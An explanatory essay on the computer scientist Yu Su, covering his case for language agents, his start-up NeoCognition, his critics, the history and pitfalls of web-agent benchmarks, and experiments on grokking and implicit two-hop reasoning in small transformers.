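# Yu Su on language agents, implicit reasoning and their risks

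## Yu Su's career and his case for language agents

Yu Su is a computer scientist at Ohio State University, where he co-directs the natural language processing group. He works on language agents, his name for AI systems that use language both to reason and to communicate while they act in an environment. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he wrote a doctorate on natural-language interfaces, which let people query data in ordinary words. According to his profile on the peer-review site OpenReview, he finished in 2018, worked at Microsoft as a senior researcher until 2024, and was also an assistant professor at Ohio State from 2020. His Microsoft team, Semantic Machines, built a conversational interface for Outlook. His AI Engineer conference biography dates his promotion to associate professor and his Sloan Research Fellowship,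 an award for early-career scientists, to 2025.

Su is also chief executive of NeoCognition, a start-up in Palo Alto. He founded it with Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, who had worked with him on Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark for agents on websites. According to NeuronFeed, a start-up directory, the company launched publicly in April 2026 with $40 million from a seed round led by Cambium Capital and Walden Catalyst Ventures. At that point it had about 15 employees, no product on the market and no detailed public account of its method, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*. The company argues that today's agents complete a task as intended only about half the time, and that agents which learn on the job will do better. Su makes much the same case in his recent talks, so he now has a commercial interest in it. He wrote his best-known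 essay in 2023, before he spun the company out of the university in 2025.

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Much of the information in that text ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call this parametric memory. Non-parametric memory is information the model can use from outside its weights, such as the prompt or a searchable store of documents.

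Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent perceives an environment, acts in it and perceives the result. A web agent does this on websites, while a computer-use agent operates a whole computer, through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through the command line. Su's deliberately broad definition in *Computer Use* (2025) covers any system that pursues a user's goals in the digital world by the means open to people, whether it clicks, types or calls another program. All of these agents need grounding, which means linking words to the right thing in an environment. For example, an agent told to "book it" has to find the right button on the page, and that button differs from site to site.

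### What language adds to an agent

Agents are nearly as old as AI, and the standard textbook definition (anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators) is broad enough to include a thermostat. In September 2023, when a program called Auto-GPT was drawing huge public interest by running a language model in a loop, Su asked in *Language agents* what was new about the latest agents. His answer was that they use language both to communicate and to think. People can give them tasks in ordinary words, and the agents can talk to one another. They think by writing out intermediate steps and then working from what they have written.

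His example is a question about how someone's weekly average sleep has changed over six months. A language agent might fetch the raw data from a database, write and run a short program to compute the averages, and draw a chart. Each step uses a different environment with its own formats. Programmers used to connect such environments by hand, but here the agent chooses among them and reconciles the formats itself. Su also argues that reasoning in words helps an agent handle situations further from its training data and lets people read its reasoning. Earlier learning agents mapped perception directly to action, so any reasoning they did was hidden in their weights and depended heavily on the training data. The essay provides no measurements to support this argument. It relies on early prompting methods such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers.

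A year later, in the slides of a 2024 lecture, Su, in *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, laid out the comparison with two earlier generations:

| | Logical agent | Neural agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Low: its logical language sets the limit | Medium: whatever a smallish network can encode | High: almost anything, especially what people can put into words |
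| Reasoning | Logical inference: sound, explicit, rigid | Inference in the weights: stochastic, implicit, rigid | Inference in language: fuzzy, semi-explicit, flexible |
| Adaptivity | Low: people must curate its knowledge | Medium: it learns from data, but needs a lot | High: it starts from the language model's prior knowledge |

The middle row contains a concession that a language agent's conclusions, unlike a logical agent's, may not follow from its premises. The term "semi-explicit" also allows for inference that is never written out.

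In the same lecture, Su treats reasoning as a kind of action. Besides acting on a website, an agent can act on an internal environment, its own running monologue, by adding text to it. Self-reflection is then reasoning about earlier reasoning. This fits what Su calls the agent-first view, in which one starts from the agent and asks what a large language model (LLM) contributes. He prefers this to what he calls the LLM-first view, in which an engineer builds scaffolding around an LLM until it behaves like an agent, because starting from the agent keeps the old problems of perception, planning and memory in sight. He also avoids the term "LLM agent", since something else may one day supply the language.

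### The comparison with human evolution

Mice learn mazes and pigs can learn a video game, but human intelligence far exceeds theirs, and Su's essay credits language for much of the difference. Language lets people reason about what did not happen, write down passing thoughts to examine later, explain their beliefs and pass knowledge on to their descendants. Earlier AI agents resembled other animals because they learned one fixed task, such as an Atari game, through long repetition. Su suggests that language agents are now making the advance that humans made with language.

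Evidence from neuroscience is in tension with this. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review studies of aphasia and brain imaging. Many people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their command of words and grammar through brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believes. Brain imaging shows that a network of areas in the left hemisphere responds when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems, which engage a different network. Fedorenko and her co-authors conclude that language reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than giving rise to it.

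The view of Fedorenko and colleagues conflicts with only part of Su's analogy. Su never held that thought requires language, and he points out that infants reason about physical objects before they can speak. Half of the benefits he lists, explaining beliefs and passing on knowledge, are forms of communication, and there Fedorenko and colleagues agree with him. They differ over his claim that language greatly strengthens an individual's thinking. They call the evidence on this complex and controversial, and add that the helpful symbols need not be words: the numeral 9 compresses nine objects as well as "nine" does. Watumull disputes their conclusion in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts, though he relies on linguistic theory and aesthetics rather than brain data.

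The findings from aphasia concern adults who had language before they lost it, and Fedorenko and her co-authors leave open whether language helps to build the capacity for thought in childhood. A language model's training looks more like that childhood case, because the model gets its abilities from text. So the brain evidence weakens the evolutionary story but doesn't refute the engineering claim. Experiments on models can settle whether a model reasons better when it writes out its steps.

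### Weights as long-term memory, the prompt as working memory

Su also compares a language model's weights to human long-term memory, because people store long-term memories mainly in the strength of connections between neurons, and a model stores what it has learned in the strength of connections between artificial ones. He compares the prompt to working memory, the small mental workspace in which a person holds a phone number or the steps of a sum. Lilian Weng, an AI researcher, had earlier matched the prompt to short-term memory and an external database to long-term memory. Su thinks working memory is a better match for the prompt than short-term memory because it includes a control unit that reasons over what it holds, as a model does over its prompt. He also doubts that a database from which an agent pulls separate items is much like human long-term memory, in which everything connects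 to everything else.

The mapping does not hold for learning. A person who hears a new fact may remember it for life, but when Su wrote, nobody had a satisfactory way to add a single fact to a model's weights without disturbing others. He therefore proposed a hybrid in which the weights hold general knowledge and skills, and an external store holds recent facts and the agent's history.

HippoRAG, a system that Su and four colleagues presented in 2024, is designed to make such a store more like human memory. Suppose someone asks which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease, and one document places Thomas at Stanford while another mentions his Alzheimer's research. A search that scores each document separately may rank both below documents about other Stanford professors and other Alzheimer's researchers. HippoRAG links names and topics across documents in a graph,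 so that both clues lead to Thomas. The design follows a theory that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, keeps an index to memories stored elsewhere. Su reports that HippoRAG matched or beat a method that searches repeatedly, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

### Can text alone give understanding?

Su now leans towards what he calls the textual twin world theory, in which a language model could in effect understand words from text alone. He says he used to hold a view similar to the common one, that a model cannot understand the word "apple" if it has only read about apples and never seen one. Under the theory, a model may "know" that an apple is a round fruit with a red, green or yellow skin and crisp, juicy flesh, that it belongs to the genus *Malus*, and that people grow it all over the world. It may also know what the words in that description mean, for instance that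 red is a colour in the visible spectrum, and what the words in those descriptions mean in turn. With enough such links, the web of concepts could come to have nearly the same structure as the world it describes. Each concept would then fit in only one place, and the model would in effect understand it.

Bender and Koller (2020) had argued the opposite in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language, and argue that a system that learns only from the form of text has no access to that link. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages and then takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk. But when a bear chases the islander at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus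 cannot help because it knows nothing about sticks or bears.

This has held up badly as a forecast of behaviour, since models that learned from text give sensible advice on practical problems of this sort. Su's theory offers an explanation: the octopus heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model reads a fair share of everything people have written. He notes that this text grew out of real experience, which may be why its structure matches the world's. Good advice still doesn't answer Bender and Koller on their own terms, because by their definition even perfect knowledge of how words relate is only knowledge of words. A more technical worry is that if two things have exactly the same relations to everything else, text cannot settle which word goes with which thing. Su is betting that few such pairs remain once the relations are rich enough, which seems plausible for apples but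 is harder to judge for the taste of an apple.

Whether a system can learn meaning from text alone matters less for agents now than it did in 2023, because current agents also look at screens and see what happens after they click. Bender and Koller never denied that a system could learn meaning from text combined with such data.

Su qualifies his argument. He thinks direct contact with the world could make learning more efficient, "possibly by orders of magnitude", even if understanding does not require it. He makes an exception for skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can hardly put into words. He describes the agents of 2023 as very unstable in their more advanced abilities, and he calls the essay heavily opinionated and in places speculative.

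In November 2024, Su, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented the argument in *Language Agents*, a tutorial at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They gave the tutorial because they felt the field had many demonstrations but no systematic account of its concepts. They softened the evolutionary comparison, saying AI "may be" following a similar path, and called the prospect both remarkable and concerning. The tutorial added three co-authors and a common outline for the subject, with risk and social impact as one of its main topics, but no new evidence for the comparison.

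### Why clever agents fail at ordinary work

By 2025 Su was puzzling over a different problem, which was why AI systems that could earn gold-medal scores on mathematical olympiad problems and write a great deal of code still struggled with routine work on a computer. He called this a modern form of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. In Su's digital version, the easy tasks are mathematics and coding, and the hard ones are chores like filing an expense claim.

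His explanation is that the digital world consists of countless "micro-worlds", each with its own rules. An issue in GitHub is a ticket in Jira, a card in Trello and a task in Asana. One shop requires a login before the address and payment, while another takes payment first. Two companies that buy the same software set it up differently. Amazon's cloud service has hundreds of tools, and professionals train for months to earn a certificate in it. Code is much easier for an agent, because the task, the work and the tests all exist as text. Su infers that no single fixed model could hold all these local rules, which also keep changing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed propose a similar idea, the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes it as the view that the world is vastly more complex than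 any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, so the tasks they do discuss are bound to look like a paradox. This is an objection to Su's label more than to his explanation. Narayanan suspects that AI does well in closed domains with quick, reliable feedback and worse in open ones, which is close to what Su says about code and offices.

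Su's argument is weaker where it moves from "no model can store every local rule" to "agents must keep learning", because a fixed model might read a site's rules from the page when it gets there. His answer relies on a distinction he drew in 2026 between two abilities.

### Intelligence, expertise and a conjecture

In *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, presented at a conference for software engineers, Su (2026) defined intelligence as the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems from the available context. Expertise is competence built up in a particular domain, and it shows in reliable, efficient action and good judgment. An expert who opens an enormous bug report goes straight to the most likely causes. An experienced assistant knows that scheduling a meeting involves rank and urgency as well as free slots, and knows when to break a rule. An intelligent system without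 expertise has to search instead, perhaps trying a hundred approaches in parallel. Su uses this to explain why agents need so much computing power and why he thinks rereading the rules on every visit is not enough. Rereading might work, but the agent would have to repeat all the computation each time and would still not know which rules matter.

In Su's account, continual learning leads from one ability to the other. He defines it as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". Each part of the definition leaves a choice to the designer. The experience might be whole episodes, single facts or human feedback. The agent might compress it into its weights, a searchable index or a library of skills, and later use it to recall, predict or plan. "Adaptive" means that what the agent already knows shapes how it stores new experience. The definition covers nearly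 every method in the field, so it helps to classify methods but not to choose between them. Su believes that agents need both parametric and non-parametric learning, and he considers how to combine them an open question.

Many others see the lack of continual learning as a serious obstacle. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among them. It contrasts them with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who has sounded more optimistic about a solution.

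Su's argument so far rests on examples that anyone can check, but his next step is a conjecture, which he presents as a "what if". He suggests that beyond some threshold of intelligence, a good enough learning method could keep adding expertise without limit, without a smarter underlying model. He calls the threshold "escape intelligence" and the result unbounded expertise from bounded intelligence. If he is right, AI companies could stop training ever larger models and work instead on learning methods, which his own company has bet on.

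He offers no experiment or derivation for this conjecture, and his own diagram counts slightly against it. The diagram puts intelligence on one axis and expertise on the other, and Su calls the two largely independent. Yet for any given learning method and amount of experience, his lines slope upwards, so a more intelligent system gains more expertise from the same experience. For the conjecture to hold, a line would have to turn vertical. Human experts are some evidence that a bounded mind can become highly skilled in one field, but they also tend to level off, and nobody has shown that machines would not. Two of Su's other hopes are in tension. He wants each company's agents to build up private know-how that protects the company from competitors, but he also wants those agents to pass their lessons back to a general model, as a new source of training data now that public text is running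 out.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue, like Su, for specialists that adapt quickly, combine several modules and use world models, which are internal models that predict what an action will lead to. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of language models. Su starts from general intelligence and adds expertise, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues deny that general intelligence exists, even in people. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern, so it has little bearing on the structured tasks that people care about. Their evidence that unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity is more relevant, although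 they grant that related tasks can help one another.

They disagree with Su most about language. They think models that generate text word by word are fragile over long tasks because errors compound. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so at an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. The second assumption is false for an agent that rereads its work and fixes mistakes, which Su's inner monologue is meant to allow.

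Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how fast it picks up new skills, while Su lists the measurement of expertise among his unsolved problems. Their measure would not solve his problem, because it leaves out reliability, the first thing he asks of an expert. It would rank an agent that learns a company's software in an hour above one that needs a week, even if the slower one ends up making fewer mistakes.

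## How well web agents work: the benchmarks

A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for deciding whether an agent completed each one. The rule caused most of the problems in measuring web agents. Between 2023 and 2025, Su co-wrote at least seven papers on building or testing these agents, six of them with Huan Sun, a colleague at Ohio State. Several of the later papers correct the earlier ones, sometimes by a lot.

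### Scoring each step against a person's choices

Earlier tests mostly used simplified copies of websites or a handful of real ones. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites in 31 domains. Crowd workers proposed tasks that stated a goal but no steps, then carried them out in a browser while a tool recorded every page and choice. The average task took about seven actions, on pages with more than 1,100 elements (buttons, links, text boxes and so on). Workers could record a state-changing action (one that alters the world outside the agent), such as booking an appointment, without performing it.

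At each step of this test, the agent receives the goal, a saved copy of the page instead of the live site, and the worker's earlier actions. It has to name the next element and say whether to click it, type in it or select an option from it. One task, on the restaurant site Tock, is to find a Boston restaurant with a pickup slot for one guest at 5pm on March 18. Because the page is long, a small model first shortlists likely elements, and a larger one chooses among a few at a time. Here the choices include a "Book a reservation" button, a drop-down menu that starts on dine-in reservations, a line of promotional text and "none of the above". The worker selected "Pickup" from the menu, so that is the right answer.

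Suppose an agent clicks "Book a reservation" first, planning to switch to pickup afterward. That might work on the real site, but the scoring counts the step as wrong, and since a task succeeds only if every step matches, the whole task fails. The agent's route can't be tested because the saved copy holds only what the worker saw. Deng and colleagues acknowledged this problem and reduced it by accepting some equivalent elements, such as the text inside a button. Even so, *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scoring rejected functionally identical elements deeper in a page's code, and that it required an agent to type into a text box without clicking on it first.

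In 2023 the best model got 52 percent of steps right on sites it had seen in training, but completed only 5 percent of whole tasks. On unfamiliar sites it got 39 percent of steps right, and it did no worse when the subject area was also new. Deng and colleagues inferred that the difficulty came more from how each site works than from its subject. Su later made the same point on a larger scale in his argument about micro-worlds.

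### Knowing what to do and finding the button

An agent can fail a step because its plan is wrong or because it cannot find the page element the plan refers to. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes with an agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, described the next action from a screenshot, such as clicking "Find Your Truck" on a rental site. In one version a person then located the element described, while in the other the model had to pick it from a list.

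On 90 tasks on live websites, the agent succeeded 51.1 percent of the time with human help and 37.8 percent without it. Poor grounding therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 points, and by more on longer tasks, where one wrong click spoils the steps after it. The higher figure may be slightly too high, since a person can guess what a vague plan means.

The paper's other comparison has held up better. Zheng and colleagues also scored these agents on saved pages, as Mind2Web does, and got 13.3 and 3.3 percent. For the agent that did its own grounding, the older method therefore missed more than nine in ten successes. It also ranked FLAN-T5, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web, above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 did better on live sites, though by only four tasks.

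*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UGround, a model built only for grounding. It takes a screenshot and a description of an element and returns the coordinates to click. Web pages are good training data for this because their code records where each element sits. The team compiled descriptions of 10 million elements by appearance, position or function. The same button might be described as a "hollow heart button", as the button below the Pokémon shirt, or as the way to mark that shirt as a favorite. On ScreenSpot, a test of finding elements on phone, desktop and web screens, UGround averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for the previous best model. A later, larger version reached 89.4 percent.

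UGround barely improved success on whole tasks, though. With GPT-4 doing the planning, an agent using UGround succeeded on 23.1 percent of one set of live tasks, compared with 21.1 percent for an agent that read the page's code. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 19.2 percent, compared with 22.1 percent. The results did show that an agent could manage with screenshots alone. But Gou and colleagues examined failures on three other benchmarks and found that most were planning errors, typically a good description of the wrong element. Planning had also seemed to limit SeeAct, which left nearly half its tasks undone even when a person found the buttons for it.

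### Planning under constraints and looking ahead

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, tested planning more directly, with 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. An agent searches a closed database of nearly four million records and has to write an itinerary that meets every constraint. Some constraints come with the request, such as a budget or a room that allows pets, and others are common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. In 2024 GPT-4 met every constraint for 0.6 percent of requests, and the other models did so for none. *TriFlow* (2025) reports that a system built on GPT-4o passed 91.1 percent of the 180 validation requests. It splits the job into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement. GPT-4o was not new by then, so most of the gain probably came from the system around it. That is good engineering but weaker evidence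 of general planning ability, because the designers knew in advance which 13 kinds of constraint the checker would apply.

On a website, unlike in a closed database, an agent often cannot undo a step, so it cannot try out "place order" to see what happens. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which has a language model predict the results of possible actions before the agent takes one. The model first proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each that remains, it briefly describes how the page would change, then rates that outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The agent averages the ratings over several predictions and takes the action with the highest average. In one example, the options are to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics"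 scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real new page and repeats the process from there.

With GPT-4o, this method raised the success rate on 100 tasks on live websites from 26 to 37 percent. On replica sites, where agents can backtrack, it reached 23.6 percent. An agent that tried actions for real and then backtracked reached 26.2 percent but took four to five times as long. Predicting a single step ahead worked best, so the method improves the choice of the next action more than the overall plan.

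WebDreamer is relevant to Su's company, which wants agents to build such world models of the workplaces they enter. Gu and colleagues trained a small prediction model on 25,000 examples from the replica sites, and it outperformed GPT-4o on those sites. This is modest evidence for specialization, although the model was trained before the agent began work.

### Why earlier scores were too high

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90 percent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, argued that such figures were badly inflated. Many tasks were too easy. An agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. The automatic judge was also too lenient because it relied on the agent's own final answer. When asked to find Nissans and Hondas for sale near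 Kentwood, Michigan, an agent called Browser Use listed a Honda in Murrieta, California, an error that such a judge can easily miss.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. While building it, the team checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that, after less than two years, 47 percent were invalid or had an outdated reference route. A live benchmark therefore needs constant updating, and scores from different dates may not come from quite the same test. The team also left out sites that block bots, though agents will encounter such sites in real use. The Google-only agent solved 22 percent of a sample of the new tasks, and 3 percent of the hardest ones.

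At least two people judged every attempt by six agents. The table compares their verdicts with those of WebJudge, an automatic judge the team built, running on OpenAI's o4-mini model.

| Agent, tested in 2025 | Success according to people (%) | Success according to WebJudge (%) | Matching verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
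| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |

Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which was more than a year old. Operator, the best of the newer agents, still made mistakes, and well over half of them involved filters and sorting. In one case, it searched for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the task specified 2004 to 2012. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

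WebJudge uses a model in three stages. The model first lists the task's requirements, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the log of actions, but not the agent's own account of its success. Its verdicts match people's 85.7 percent of the time, against 78.7 percent for WebVoyager's judge running on the same model. The errors partly cancel out, so its success rates differ from people's by only 3.8 points on average, though its rate for Claude Computer Use 3.7 was nine points lower than theirs. A lead of three or four points under this judge is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

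Later results also show how much an agent's performance depends on the software around the model. In October 2025, the best Online-Mind2Web score on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3 percent, from GPT-5 running inside SeeAct at a cost of $171. Claude Sonnet 4 running inside Browser Use scored 40.0 percent and cost $1,577. Both scores are well below Operator's from months earlier, which was assessed by human judges.

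By June 2026 small open models had overtaken these systems. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on live websites with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They beat GPT-5 and the OpenAI and Gemini computer-use agents on Online-Mind2Web, and averaged 68 to 69 percent across that benchmark and two others. In July, *StructAgent* (2026) reported that an agent using an open 27-billion-parameter model completed 52.3 percent of a set of Mind2Web tasks, as scored by a judge like WebJudge. It did best at finding information and worse at shopping and travel, where each site has its own sequence of steps and pop-ups.

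Agents now achieve the success rates that earlier claims overstated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts current success on WebVoyager at about 85 to 90 percent, on the tasks that still work. Those tasks are still easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how well agents do harder ones.

### Grading long searches

Online-Mind2Web tasks are short, and most end in a state that a screenshot can show. In a research task, by contrast, an agent may visit dozens of sites and return a long answer whose correct content changes from week to week. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which Su also co-authored, contains 130 such tasks, each with its own grading program. The team spent over 1,000 hours on them.

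Each program follows a tree-shaped rubric. Each branch ends in a yes-or-no check, such as whether a wardrobe is under a given price or whether the cited page confirms that price. The checks are grouped under headings, and some items are marked critical. A heading scores 0 if any critical item under it scores below 1. Otherwise it scores the average of its non-critical items, or 1 if it has none. If a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a total budget, an answer with four acceptable pieces scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Only a score of 1 counts as full success. The average rubric has 50 nodes, and the largest has 603.

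A language model extracts the claims from an answer and checks them against the cited pages. When a person reviewed 720 of these checks, the model was wrong on seven, an accuracy of 99 percent, and the person had made 27 mistakes. The paper contrasts this with accuracies below 90 percent for judges of simpler web tasks, but WebJudge's accuracy is for whole tasks, while this one is for single checks. The judge is less reliable at grading whole answers than 99 percent suggests. The 720 checks came from 30 answers, so the seven errors could have affected as many as seven answers, or nearly a quarter, though probably fewer of the final grades were wrong, because not every check decides the result.

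In 2025 the best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, fully succeeded on 28 percent of tasks. People succeeded on 54 percent of a 30-task subset and took about twice as long. Operator, though skilled at using websites, succeeded on 10 percent. People's most common error was breaking one of the task's conditions through tiredness or haste (one listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as American). The systems, by contrast, cited web addresses that did not exist. These figures predate the current generation of models, but they show that an agent could be fairly good at operating websites and still poor at a long job made up of easy steps.

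### Do agents fail half the time?

The Next Web pointed out that Su's company has published no benchmark to support its claim that agents do tasks as intended about half the time. That figure would have been reasonable in early 2025, though too high for most of the agents in the table above. It is too low for the best agents of 2026, at least on benchmark tasks.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026) gives success rates for six agents on ten kinds of website, including mail, calendars, shopping and housing. Anthropic's agent succeeded on 78 to 93 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of site, and OpenAI's on 67 to 91 percent. The open models' success rates were closer to half. Qwen3.5-122B ranged from 26 to 74 percent, and three other agents fell below 20 percent on calendars.

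The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) suggests that agents do about as well when they have to change something as when they only look things up. Its best model completed 73.9 percent of 812 tasks on WebArena-Verified, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, and 73.3 percent of the 374 tasks that required a state-changing action. For work on a whole computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

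Su's practical point still holds after the correction. A worker who gets one job in four wrong needs supervision, and none of these scores measures the damage a failed attempt does, which safety tests such as WebGuard and RedTeamCUA examine. "As intended" may also be a stricter standard than any benchmark applies, because benchmark tasks state their requirements, whereas an office assistant has to know many that nobody states. The true rate in offices could well be near half, but a company that sells a fix for the problem should publish the measurement.

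### Code, office work and practice

Su says that agents are good at code but unreliable at everyday computer use. The first claim is still supported by the evidence: *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that coding agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, remain clearly above 2024 levels even after large corrections for weak tests and for tasks that had leaked into training data. The second claim is harder to defend now that the best agents complete around three quarters of the tasks on some web benchmarks. Comparing coding and web scores would not show which kind of work agents do better, because there is no common scale for the difficulty of fixing a bug and changing a hotel booking. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox, that nobody samples tasks fairly, also applies to this comparison.

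The recent gains support Su's explanation more than his verdict. In AI Engineer's summary of his view, agents are good at code because code gives clear feedback. If so, they should improve on websites once engineers supply feedback there, and in OpenWebRL they did. Small models with practice beat much larger ones without it, roughly as one would expect from his distinction between intelligence and expertise. But the small models practiced during training, on many sites. A single round of general practice may be enough for most work, in which case agents would need to learn on the job less than Su thinks.

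Ordinary benchmarks cannot decide this because their tasks are isolated. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) explains that without a suitable structure in the tasks, a stronger model may score higher without learning anything. A proper test needs a sequence in which early tasks contain something useful for later ones, so that researchers can compare the same agent with and without its experience. AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, uses such controlled sequences. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it tests memory and the ability to combine lessons across tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning. It does not cover office software, where Su expects learning on the job to matter most.

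## Implicit reasoning: controlled experiments on what models learn

A language agent reasons in writing, but a model can also reason implicitly, combining facts from its weights without writing out the steps in between. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Asked when Barack's wife was born, it might write "Michelle" first and then recall her birth year, or it might reason implicitly and answer "1964" straight away.

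Studies up to 2024 repeatedly found that models often failed to combine two facts they knew, and that larger models had the same trouble. The problem is hard to study in a commercial model, because outsiders can't tell whether its training text already contained the answer. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue, Su and Huan Sun (2024) avoided this by training small models from scratch on invented facts. Their models were transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, in which text passes through a stack of layers.

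### Joining two facts

The models had to learn this rule:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

In the example, h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "born in" and t is 1964. The model receives h, r₁ and r₂ and must predict t. Michelle, the "bridge" between the two facts, never appears in the question. Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop.

The invented world had 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. Wang and colleagues trained the model on all of these and on many combined facts, which they built from only 95 percent of the single facts. They then used two tests, both of which a model that had fully learned the rule would pass. The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training. The out-of-distribution test used combinations of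 the remaining 5 percent, which had appeared only singly.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but had never answered more than 9.2 percent of the in-distribution questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training past this point, where one would normally stop and conclude that the model had memorized the data, and after roughly 50 times as many steps its accuracy on these questions was close to perfect. At their batch size, that is more than a thousand passes through the same data. This late jump in accuracy is called grokking, and earlier researchers had seen it mainly in arithmetic and other small algorithmic tasks. On the out-of-distribution questions, the model had made no progress after 2 million steps.

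The model generalized faster when the ratio of combined facts to single ones was higher, but not when it was given more data of the same kind. The ratio was 7.2 in the run above. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay nearly disappeared.

### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find the circuit, the path of internal computation that produces the answer. One of them, the logit lens, converts the network's internal state at some layer into a word, as if that layer were the last. It shows what information a state holds, but not whether the network uses it.

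Causal tracing tests whether a network uses a particular internal state to produce its answer. The researchers run the network on a normal question and record its internal states. They then change one word of the question so that the answer changes, and record the states again. Finally, they rerun the original question with a single state pasted in from the altered run, and check whether the answer changes. They measure the strength of the connection between that state and the answer as the share of examples in which the answer changes.

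By layer 5 of the eight-layer network, the state at the word "wife" held the bridge, Michelle, while the state at "born in" still held only "born in". The upper layers then combined the two to retrieve 1964. Michelle was readable at layer 5 even before grokking, but replacing that representation made little difference to the answer until accuracy began to rise. The first hop therefore formed early in training and the second formed late. In between, the network was probably matching whole questions to memorized answers.

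Memorizing already gave the model a perfect score on the training data. Wang and colleagues explain why it still switched to the two-hop circuit by counting the facts each solution has to store. Memorizing takes the 40,000 single facts plus 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 combined ones, or 313,600 in all. The two-hop circuit stores the single facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops. That makes at most 80,000, about a quarter as many. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller and in the long run favors the solution that stores fewer facts. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier, which is consistent with this explanation.

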